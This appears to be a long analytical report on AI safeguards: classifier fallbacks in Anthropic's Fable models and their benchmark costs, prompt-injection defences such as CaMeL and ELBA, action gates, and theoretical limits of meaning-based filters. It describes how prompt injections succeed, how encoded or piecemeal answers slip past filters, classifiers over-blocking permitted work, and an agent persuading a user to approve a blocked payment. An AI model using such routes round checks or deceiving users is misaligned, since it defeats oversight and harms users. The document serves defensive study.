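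The August update is the most informative of these changes because only the outer layer improved, while the model's weights stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in tests across the company's products. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. Most of the fallbacks in June were therefore avoidable. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so we can't tell whether the update slightly increased risk.

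The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but now sent them to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable therefore cannot yet be used for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again shared a set of weights, which was new for this version. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually ships, because Anthropic considers that technique more typical of attackers. In the company's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a stronger model, with expanded programmes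 for verified security and biology users.

The fallback models haven't kept up with Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that in most of the company's applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although the company now also sells the stronger Opus 5.5. Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, suggest how much this could reduce performance. Opus 5 scored 29.0%, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Sending such tasks to Opus 5 would not have lowered Fable 5's score, but it could lower Fable 5.2's by about 45 points on the tasks diverted. The test covers many sciences, and the classifiers would flag only some of its tasks. Still, the same number of classifier mistakes reduces performance more when the main model improves and the fallback doesn't.

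### What outside testers could measure

Testers outside Anthropic had no access to Mythos 5, so they could only compare Fable 5 with other models, or with itself under different scoring rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly science questions. The company counted the fallback answers as Fable's, and the combined system still ranked first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's.

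Another evaluator, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 twice, once including Opus 4.8's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score hardly changed, going from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

If both scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point difference between them consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable answered the other 55.6% correctly. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered at least 84% of the flagged questions correctly.

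The choice of fallback greatly affected accuracy. With the same weights and classifiers, a student using Anthropic's app would have got the right answer 93% of the time, while a program without the fallback would have got it 56% of the time. Neither score measures what users lost compared with Mythos 5, and GPQA Diamond is too easy to reveal much of that loss, since even a perfect model could have beaten the blended system by only 6.8 points.

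Agents' Last Exam is a harder benchmark that tests agents on long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of these tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. This 5.2-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of falling back to Opus 4.8, because the two groups contain different tasks and the diverted ones may have been harder or easier.

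A more useful comparison is Opus 4.8's score on the undiverted tasks, which was 15.8%, 7 points below Fable's. If Fable would have had the same lead on the diverted tasks, which made up about 35% of the test, the safeguards lowered its overall score by about 2.5 points. This is a rough guess, since Fable's lead might be larger or smaller on scientific work. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Pass rates of 22.8% on 65% of the tasks and 17.6% on the other 35% would give 21.0% overall, but the evaluators reported 22.0%.

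How often interventions occurred varied greatly with what people asked. The rates below are all for Fable 5. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and its figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card.

| Requests | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis index | about 8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% |
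| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38% to 44% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | nearly 100% |

These rates count different things (sessions, questions, or attempts at a task), so small differences between them mean little. But the large differences show that the rate for ordinary sessions is a poor guide to the rate for difficult technical work. People mostly ask a chatbot for things that a weaker model could also do. The tests that best measure a model's upper-bound capability contain much more science and engineering, and the classifiers flagged those subjects far more often.

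The outer layer also made testing harder. The agent program Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified test because Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic and the foundation didn't want to expose its secret questions. Any result with the classifiers on could also go out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusted them.

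### Comparing Fable with Mythos directly

Anthropic has published scores for both products on several tests. R&D World (2026) reproduces most of the June figures, and the later figures come from Anthropic's own pages.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
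| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 |

The safeguards barely reduced performance on ordinary programming and computer use. For a developer who fixes bugs in open-source projects, Fable 5 provided an outer layer that blocked dangerous work while preserving the best performance.

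The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results are less favourable. The safeguards intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the wrapped system scored 3.7 points lower overall than the strong model alone. If the whole gap comes from those attempts, the strong model alone would have scored about 18 points higher on them (3.7 / 0.209).

Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. The safeguards intervened in a fifth of the attempts but erased 70% of Mythos 5's lead, so the average loss on the affected attempts was more than three times the average difference between the two models. These figures are rough because the scores are noisy. But they suggest that the classifiers intervened mainly where Mythos 5's advantage was largest, or that switching models partway through a task itself lowers performance, because the new model has to continue from a plan and half-finished files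 that it didn't create.

The gap for version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also 5.1 points, has attracted the most attention. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each of the 66 tasks and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. It reports a standard error (a measure of how much a score varies by chance) of 1.6 to 2 points for every score. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is between √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.3 and √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The gap is therefore 1.8 to 2.3 times its standard error. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance, so some doubt remains. Both products attempted the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison would probably show whether the gap is due to chance.

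Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", according to a launch-page footnote quoted in paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Vellum, a software company, reports the same explanation. The word "earlier" may mean that Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers used in the test, in which case users of the released product lose less performance than the gap suggests.

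paddo, a software blogger, points out that Anthropic describes the tasks as mostly computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and work on graphics processors. None of that is cybersecurity. If he is right, the whole gap consists of false positives, and the safeguards cost about 8% of the model's score on work that no policy forbids. Anthropic's description covers only the test's main emphasis, though, so a few of the tasks may well involve security.

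There is no clear evidence that version 5.2 has narrowed the gap. Its two scores on Terminal-Bench-Science differ by only 0.7 points, and the standard errors for earlier models on that test were 3.5 to 4.5 points. But the earlier gap was measured on a different test, and Anthropic has published neither a Mythos 5.1 score for Terminal-Bench-Science nor a pair of 5.2 scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0. The safeguards may have become more precise, or Terminal-Bench-Science may trigger them less.

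These scores are averages over attempts, so they don't directly measure the ceiling. As in the virology example, a user's ceiling falls only if the classifiers flag the same task every time. The 20.9% for Terminal-Bench is a share of attempts, so it could come from a few tasks flagged every time or from many flagged occasionally. Since only Anthropic can run both products, everyone else depends on its choice of tests and its scoring. On two other tests, paddo notes, the company gave Fable a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, which makes the loss look larger than it would be for someone with a fallback.

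Fable 5.1 is intentionally less capable than Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on vulnerabilities in an old version of Firefox, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 diverts such requests so consistently that Anthropic considers its cybersecurity performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and doesn't report it separately.

### Did the safeguards improve the worst outputs?

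There is good evidence that the safeguards hinder people who want to misuse the model. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, and the model complied with none of them. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way around Fable 5's safeguards in a brief initial test.

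In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Opus 5 showed the same effect with its own fallbacks. The finding comes from an audit of about 720 investigations per system, in each of which one AI tried to draw out bad behaviour, usually over many simulated conversations, and another scored the results.

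The argument for outer layers depends on the fallback being at least as good as whatever it replaces, which isn't true here. Suppose a user asks for help with a cyberattack, which the strong model would have refused. The classifier correctly flags the request based on its subject and passes it to an older model, which is a little easier to persuade and gives a partial answer.

The effect was small, and the comparison is imperfect. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 also had classifiers for every area except cybersecurity, but they could only stop a conversation, not pass it to another model. So the audit partly compares replacing an answer with blocking it. Anthropic also points out that a less capable model gives less capable help. Its audit mostly measured whether a system was willing to give slight assistance, not how dangerous the assistance was. If the floor is judged by the most harm an answer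 could do, Fable's may still be higher than Mythos's.

A layer could avoid some of this by querying the strong model first. If the strong model refused, the layer would deliver that refusal. Otherwise, it would use the fallback's answer. This would require extra computation, and it wouldn't help when both models answered requests they should have refused.

The weaker fallback matters more in prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need a very capable model, because a less capable agent does just as much harm if it forwards private messages to a stranger.

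Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its usual fallbacks but without its extra defences against prompt injection. The table separates attacks that reached the fallback model from those that reached Fable 5.1. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures Anthropic reports.

| Test | Share diverted | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
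| Public benchmark of attacks | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |
| Coding, automated attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% | about 1% |

The fallback made no difference on the public benchmark, but in the coding tests, every successful attack was against the fallback model. The automated attacker's overall success rate was 9.26% against Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable public model, and 2.68% against the cheaper Opus 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of this gap to the fallback.

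These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the models, for two reasons. First, the classifiers didn't select requests at random, and the requests that looked most like cybersecurity may have contained the most effective attacks. Second, the automated attackers trained on earlier Claude models, and testers wrote the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would run the same attacks against Mythos 5.1 with no fallback, but Anthropic doesn't report one. The stronger attacker also sometimes succeeded against Fable 5 directly.

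Other external layers made prompt-injection attacks succeed much less often. Anthropic's prompt-injection probes check the results of an agent's actions for hidden instructions before the agent sees them. They reduced the attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% for the first automated attacker and from 56.87% to 12.80% for the stronger one. In the browser test, the probes combined with a classifier that checks the agent's actions reduced the rate from 2.64% to zero. The stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, though it had 200 attempts at each and had trained on those scenarios.

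So a filter against misuse can weaken a system's resistance to prompt injection, even when the filter works as designed. Testing it only on harmful requests from users would not reveal the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

In its first two days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping to develop other frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it limits the model's "effectiveness" on such requests, such as building the systems for a model's initial training or designing specialised chips. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology, would "not be visible to the user".

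The layer clearly limited capability here, because it worsened an answer that might have had nothing wrong with it. Any safety benefit would have come from slowing down the user. A chip designer or a university researcher could send the same kind of request without competing with Anthropic, just as an administrator and an intruder can ask for the same script. Anthropic's possible reply, that this work was never permitted because its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, would not cover those users.

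Hiding the safeguard made the loss harder to deal with. Users who get a refusal can rephrase the request, apply for access or switch to another model. If they get a deliberately weakened answer instead, they may assume it is the best available and build on it, so the layer lowers the minimum quality they can count on as well as the maximum they can get.

Anthropic reversed the decision on 11 June after strong public criticism. In the revised system card, it describes a visible fallback to an Opus model and states that the safeguard is "no longer different in nature" from the others. By version 5.1, the fallback for this work was Opus 5.

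After the change, an engineer with a flagged request still gets a weaker model's answer, but the engineer now knows this and testers can measure the limitation. The evaluators at Agents' Last Exam could separate Fable's work from Opus 4.8's because the switches appeared in a log. If the safeguard had been hidden, they would have seen only a lower score and might reasonably have concluded that Fable wasn't very good at the task.

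## Can restricting an agent's actions preserve what it can accomplish?

An agent's actions are often easier to check than its text. A payment has a recipient and an amount, and a file deletion names a file, so a gate can compare each field with a rule. The gate doesn't have to interpret the model's text, which a filter for dangerous biology must do.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user forwards a supplier's invoice for £1,840 to an agent and writes "pay this invoice". Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a gate that could handle the request as follows:

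1. The server records what the user has authorised, say one payment of up to £2,000 to an approved supplier.
2. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment to a particular account. It also fills in a form that states what the payment should do.
3. The gate compares the proposal and the form with facts that the server holds itself, such as the supplier's account number. The amount paid can't exceed the amount on the form, which can't exceed the user's limit.
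4. The gate denies the payment if anything contradicts those facts, and sends it to a person if something is missing or uncertain. Otherwise it allows the payment.
5. A separate program that holds the bank password makes the payment. If a person had to approve it, the gate checks everything again first, because the facts may have changed.

The form can make the gate stricter, but it never gives the agent more authority. If the agent proposes a payment of £18,400, the gate denies it whether the agent misread the invoice or meant to steal the money.

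The gate can only check a payment against its records, though, so it will stop a legitimate payment if the supplier has just changed banks, and it can't check whether the supplier delivered the goods. Zhu and Wang's gate gave the intended result in all 136 of their test scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves, and the version they connected to an application drafted actions without carrying them out.

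### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The invoice might also contain hidden instructions to the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects against this by dividing the work between two models. With the invoice, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
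2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the invoice's text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so both numbers carry a label showing that they came from an untrusted file.
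5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies it.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to email the customer list to a stranger may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that sends an email, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

Hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a thief's account number. With the labels, a policy can prevent this theft by blocking payments to any account whose number came from an untrusted file. But a genuine invoice is also an untrusted file, so the policy blocks legitimate payments too.

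### Which tasks does the protection lose?

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office tasks in four settings, including banking and the messaging service Slack, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's performance loss on this benchmark as comparatively modest. Two other groups reran CaMeL with newer models and found a much larger loss when its policies were on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) used the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, and Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) used the Slack tasks in *Language-Based Agent Control*. Both groups also tested their own systems, Randori and ELBA respectively. The ranges cover different models.

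| Tasks, without attacks | System | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (16 tasks, three runs each) | CaMeL | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| Banking | Randori | not tested | 65–75% |
| Slack (21 tasks) | CaMeL | 13–17 tasks | 4–6 tasks |
| Slack | ELBA | 14–18 tasks | 8–10 tasks |

With its policies off, CaMeL still separates the plan from the data, so the last two columns show the loss from the policies alone. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the loss is large in both settings. *SecureClaw* (2026) also reports low completion for an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the full set of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

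Many of the lost tasks resemble the invoice. Three of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for instance by paying a bill. The agent can't do this if the policy forbids sensitive actions based on untrusted files. The user asked for the payment and nobody would object to it, so this is a loss on the permitted-tasks reading. The policy's author wants to prevent payments the user didn't intend, but the policy as written also blocks payments the user requested. Because the gate blocks the payment every time, it lowers the agent's upper bound as well as its average performance.

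The agent does worse on other tasks because the planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the data. Planning first works for "pay this invoice" but not for "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the right steps depend on the messages. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change more as the agent works. Every defended agent based on GPT-4o, an old model, completed far fewer of these tasks than the undefended agent.

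The policies added little protection in Garby and colleagues' tests. With the policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with them on, none of 588 did. The policies therefore cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half to stop the roughly 1% of attacks that succeeded without them. But those were standard attacks, and Zhou and colleagues found that newer models resisted all 105 standard Slack attacks even with the policies off.

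To simulate a much stronger attacker, Zhou and colleagues forced ELBA's helper agents to obey every hidden instruction. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack by a third to 44%. The policies therefore help if the model can be fooled, but they limit what the agents can do for users even when nobody is attacking.

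### Can newer systems lose less?

Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks by allowing exceptions. In Randori, before the planning model has seen any untrusted data, it can "endorse" an untrusted value, such as the account number in the invoice, for a particular use. Without endorsement, task completion fell by about 10 to 12 points for the two models they tested.

Only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded against Randori, and both involved the same task. The user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, but the attacker had replaced that bill with a different one. Randori paid it, as its plan required. Labels can't distinguish the real bill from the false one, because both come from the same untrusted source. Garby and colleagues note that the same problem appeared in CaMeL's original evaluation.

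ELBA lets an agent read data, think, and then choose its next step. The agent writes its actions as a program, and a type checker rejects any program that could perform a kind of action the policy doesn't allow. While the program runs, further checks stop untrusted data from reaching places it shouldn't. With these policies, ELBA completes about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL, but far fewer than it does without them.

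*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss with a similar system called TACIT. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote checked programs than when they called tools directly. On a set of programming problems, one model solved 41.7% instead of 43.3%, a difference of about five problems out of 300. These results mostly measure how writing actions in a new form affects performance, because few of the tasks required anything the gate would forbid. On AgentDojo, TACIT's completion rate was in a similar range to CaMeL's.

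TACIT did better on tasks involving secrets. It wraps secret data so that the agent can have a trusted model summarise it but can't print or send it. During attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of these and routine tasks with the wrapping, compared with 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the gap may come partly from their set-up, since the unprotected model sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack. If so, a reliable gate may let a cautious model keep working.

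Simpler gates can also block attacks while leaving the agent able to complete most tasks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a gate on the banking tasks cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, while the task completion rate under attack fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. All three attacks that got through changed the user's password.

### Could a rule hold against any intelligence?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for action gates. It argues that a small, formally verified module could enforce rules on an AI with "infinite intelligence" whose goal is to cause a catastrophe.

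The AI sends every command to this module, which alone can operate the controls. The module passes commands that obey the rules and replaces the others with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. In a self-driving car, for example, it might cap the steering angle at a value that depends on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues say that the AI is responsible for the upper bounds of performance and the module for the lower bounds of safety.

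Digital signatures stop the AI from replacing the module or its rules. Forging a signature would mean guessing a secret key, and intelligence doesn't help with guessing. Wang and colleagues estimate that if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
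- The AI attacks only through software and networks, never physically.
- People can write rules that would prevent disaster if fully enforced.
- The cryptography is sound and nobody leaks a key.
- The module has no bugs, which Wang and colleagues consider achievable because it is small and its inputs are limited.

The formal proof depends largely on the assumption that some rule makes every command acceptable after the module has corrected it, whatever the AI asked for. The rest of the proof shows that the right module is running with the right rule. That is useful because an attacker would want to replace them, but the proof assumes that the rule itself is good enough. None of the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues list involves persuading an authorised person to sign a bad rule. Requiring several signatures, as they suggest, would make this harder.

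The effect on the ceiling also depends on the rule. A rule that suits ordinary driving may reduce performance in the rare cases where the AI's skill matters most. For example, a limit on steering would prevent an unusually sharp swerve, even if a skilled driver could use one to avoid a child in the road. In Wang and colleagues' diagram, by contrast, the module cuts off the AI's failures and leaves its good performance alone.

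### Does the gate cover every action?

A gate can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. For example, if a company checks its agent's emails for private data but not its web browser, the agent can still send the data out through the browser. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares what a system can do with what its rules cover. Actions outside the rules are a risk, and rules about actions the system can't take are "theater". McCann argues that the two boundaries have to match exactly.

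He bases part of this argument on Rice's theorem (1953). By this theorem, if some programs have a particular property in their behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has that property. Obeying the policy in every action is such a property, so no tool can inspect any possible agent program and always determine correctly whether it obeys the policy.

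McCann lets programs compute freely but gives them no direct way to act. A program can only submit a request, such as "send this email", and a single gate carries it out if the request has the right permission. This is easy to decide, and in McCann's own system the checks added no measurable delay.

The theorem doesn't fully support McCann's wider argument. It limits judgements about everything a program might do, but checking each request as it arrives doesn't require any predictions. The monitors Schneider studied work this way and can be placed around any program. So the theorem is a good reason not to approve an agent by inspecting its code, but it doesn't show that a gate has to be part of the original design.

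McCann also argues that full coverage can't be added to an existing system as an extra layer, because components that can already act directly will bypass it. This is true as long as those direct routes remain. But Odersky and colleagues report that existing agents can connect to TACIT without modification. An agent may not need rebuilding if someone removes all its other ways of reaching files, networks and tools. Finding them all could be most of the work in a large system.

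McCann concedes that full coverage doesn't make a policy good, and that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". A bad policy could fail to protect anyone or forbid most of the agent's useful work.

### What AgentWarden measured

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, which limits the tools an agent is shown. To summarise a document, an agent is shown 4 tools instead of 15, and none that run system commands. A second layer checks each tool call before it runs.

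On AgentDojo, AgentWarden barely reduced the completion of ordinary tasks, from 90.7% to 89.7%, but it gave hardly any protection against attacks, whose success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%.

Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks work through the text tools return, whereas AgentWarden checks the calls the agent makes. But most successful attacks also end in a call, such as a payment to the attacker. AgentWarden probably let these calls through because the agent was allowed to use those tools. If a task involves a payment, a rule that only lists permitted tools also permits a payment to the attacker. CaMeL can stop that payment because it checks where the account number came from.

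AgentWarden did better in Sidik and Rokach's own test. Of the test's 100 hostile tasks, it blocked 38, the model refused 54, and the remaining 8 led to no dangerous tool call. But about 22 of the 117 calls it blocked across the whole test were harmless attempts to write files. One of the agent frameworks they tried could also run commands without going through AgentWarden, the kind of gap McCann warns about.

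AgentWarden also tries to learn which tools each type of task needs. Its training rewarded finishing the task and using a large share of the available tools, and penalised blocked calls. The learned policy offered the same single tool, a memory search, for every type of task, so Sidik and Rokach fell back on handwritten rules. They attribute this to the simulated training, in which an agent always used a fixed share of whatever tools it had. The simulation therefore couldn't show how lacking a necessary tool affects an agent.

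### Allowed steps with a forbidden result

If a policy lets an agent spend up to £2,000 a day and the agent attempts three payments of £1,900 in one day, a gate that checks each payment separately will allow all three. A gate that keeps a running total will block the second and third. This stateful gate can be just as exact as the simpler one, but someone has to work out in advance which total to track.

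Information leaks are harder to add up. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send emails, but not to send the file's contents to a stranger. CaMeL's labels handle this by following the data from step to step, but Garby and colleagues found that they can miss information revealed by a step the program skipped.

The labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and showed that data one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next as a trusted instruction. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately is never enough if any tool returns untrusted data. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and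 0% with the separate channels.

McCann, by contrast, says that a system built from governed components is itself governed. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties. If all of each agent's actions pass through a gate, so do all of the group's, but the gates may still allow a combination of actions that the user would have forbidden.

A layer can also check the whole plan before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules about the order of steps. In one example, a security team must approve any decision to disconnect a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can add the missing step. The task can then proceed, whereas an ordinary gate might block it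 after hours of work.

Checking a plan in advance also helps with rules that require something to happen eventually, which a gate on irreversible actions can't enforce during execution. For example, the checker can reject a plan that opens an incident ticket and never closes it. However, it can't guarantee that the closing step will work, and it may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

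A policy that tracks an agent's earlier steps can restrict its later work. Under one of ELBA's policies, an agent that has read data from an untrusted website loses permission to do anything the website isn't trusted to do, which could stop it from finishing an unrelated task. ELBA avoids some of these restrictions by having a helper agent read the website, so only the helper loses permissions.

### Harm through words

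An action gate protects against only the actions it controls. An agent that can't pay a false invoice can still write to the user, "The supplier has changed banks. I've checked the new details, so please approve the payment." The user then makes the payment that the gate would have blocked. The agent may be lying or may have believed a forged letter, but the gate detects neither because the agent has taken no forbidden action.

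Sidik and Rokach saw a simpler case: a small model answered a harmful request with written instructions instead of a tool call, and AgentWarden didn't intervene. They added an optional text filter, which caught all four dangerous answers in a very small test. McCann explicitly excludes what models say from his argument.

A chatbot that only answers questions may take no actions that could be controlled, so the outer layer has to judge the meaning of its answers, which is error-prone. For an agent that moves money, the gate still blocks the most direct way to cause harm, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of persuasion. Asking a person to approve more actions may not solve it either, because, as Odersky and colleagues point out, people who see too many requests for confirmation start to ignore them.

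### When the best solution needs a forbidden tool

Let *A* be the set of all actions an agent could take and *P* the set the gate permits. Let *V*(*A*) and *V*(*P*) be the value of the best result the agent could reach with each set. Every plan that uses only permitted actions is also available without the gate, so *V*(*P*) can't exceed *V*(*A*). The two are equal if at least one best plan uses only permitted actions.

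An agent that only has to pay a known supplier loses nothing if the gate hides the tool for running system commands. An agent that has to summarise 50,000 rows of sales data might lose a lot, even though the task itself is permitted, because the best summary may require writing and running a program.

A more precise restriction can often avoid this loss. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles a bibliography and may add only entries from a trusted database. One way to enforce this rule is to give the agent a single tool that fetches an entry and saves it. The agent then can't write code to sort or filter the entries, so it has to look through them one at a time to find the earliest paper. ELBA lets the agent run any calculation it likes and enforces the same rule when the agent saves the file, by accepting only entries from the database.

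It is better to restrict what an agent can change in the world than what it can compute, at least where the gate can distinguish the two. That is difficult with an ordinary command line, which can be used both to calculate an average and to delete the database. Banning the command line is easy and safe, but it removes every good solution that needs it.

Restrictions may hinder stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol tended to reduce performance less as models improved, and only modestly for the strongest ones, presumably because a better model can more often find a permitted way to do the task. But if there is no permitted way, the model's skill doesn't help. For example, an agent that may pay only the accounts on file can't pay a new supplier's first invoice until someone confirms the supplier's account and adds it.

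## Does an outer layer still work when the AI is more capable than its overseer?

The most reliable checks so far, such as counting records or comparing an account number with a list, work equally well however skilled the AI is. The strongest argument against outer layers is about outputs that these checks don't cover. As an AI becomes more capable, its overseer can follow less of its work, and a bad output can do more harm. A checker much weaker than the AI will miss some bad outputs, and one as strong as the AI is another powerful AI that somebody has to trust. A layer that works well for a while may also encourage people to deploy stronger AIs, which would make its eventual failure more harmful.

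### Can a filter judge a text by its meaning?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal filter as one that delivers a permissible text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permissible one. Such a filter would be sound and transparent. The paper argues that it can't exist if the policy concerns what a text means.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which McCann also used. It is relevant because an answer may contain a program, and whether the answer is harmful then depends on what the program does. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

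Their main theorem covers answers of limited length, so it avoids this objection. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the recipient can decode.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the recipient knows.

These rule out a useful filter. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, there is a reversible code that turns some forbidden text into it, and the recipient may know that code. The permitted text could therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to forbid it too. This holds for every permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

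If two traders have secretly agreed that "the roses are late this year" means "sell the shares", a censor who reads only their letter can't discover the hidden meaning.

The theorem's standard is very demanding: the filter has to block any text that might have a forbidden meaning for someone. We can't use the theorem to estimate how often a real filter misses harmful answers. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that checks the request along with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

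Glukhov and colleagues also argue that harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole, which a filter misses if it checks each part in a separate conversation. This applies even to filters that check only the wording, and it resembles the case of the agent whose three payments were each within its limit. But the user has to know how the parts fit together. Every text is made of harmless letters, for example, but the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. The danger therefore depends on whether the parts or the knowledge of how to assemble them is harder to obtain, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing it case by case. In theory, any filter that allows at least two different answers can leak a forbidden text in small pieces, though a single page would take thousands of requests.

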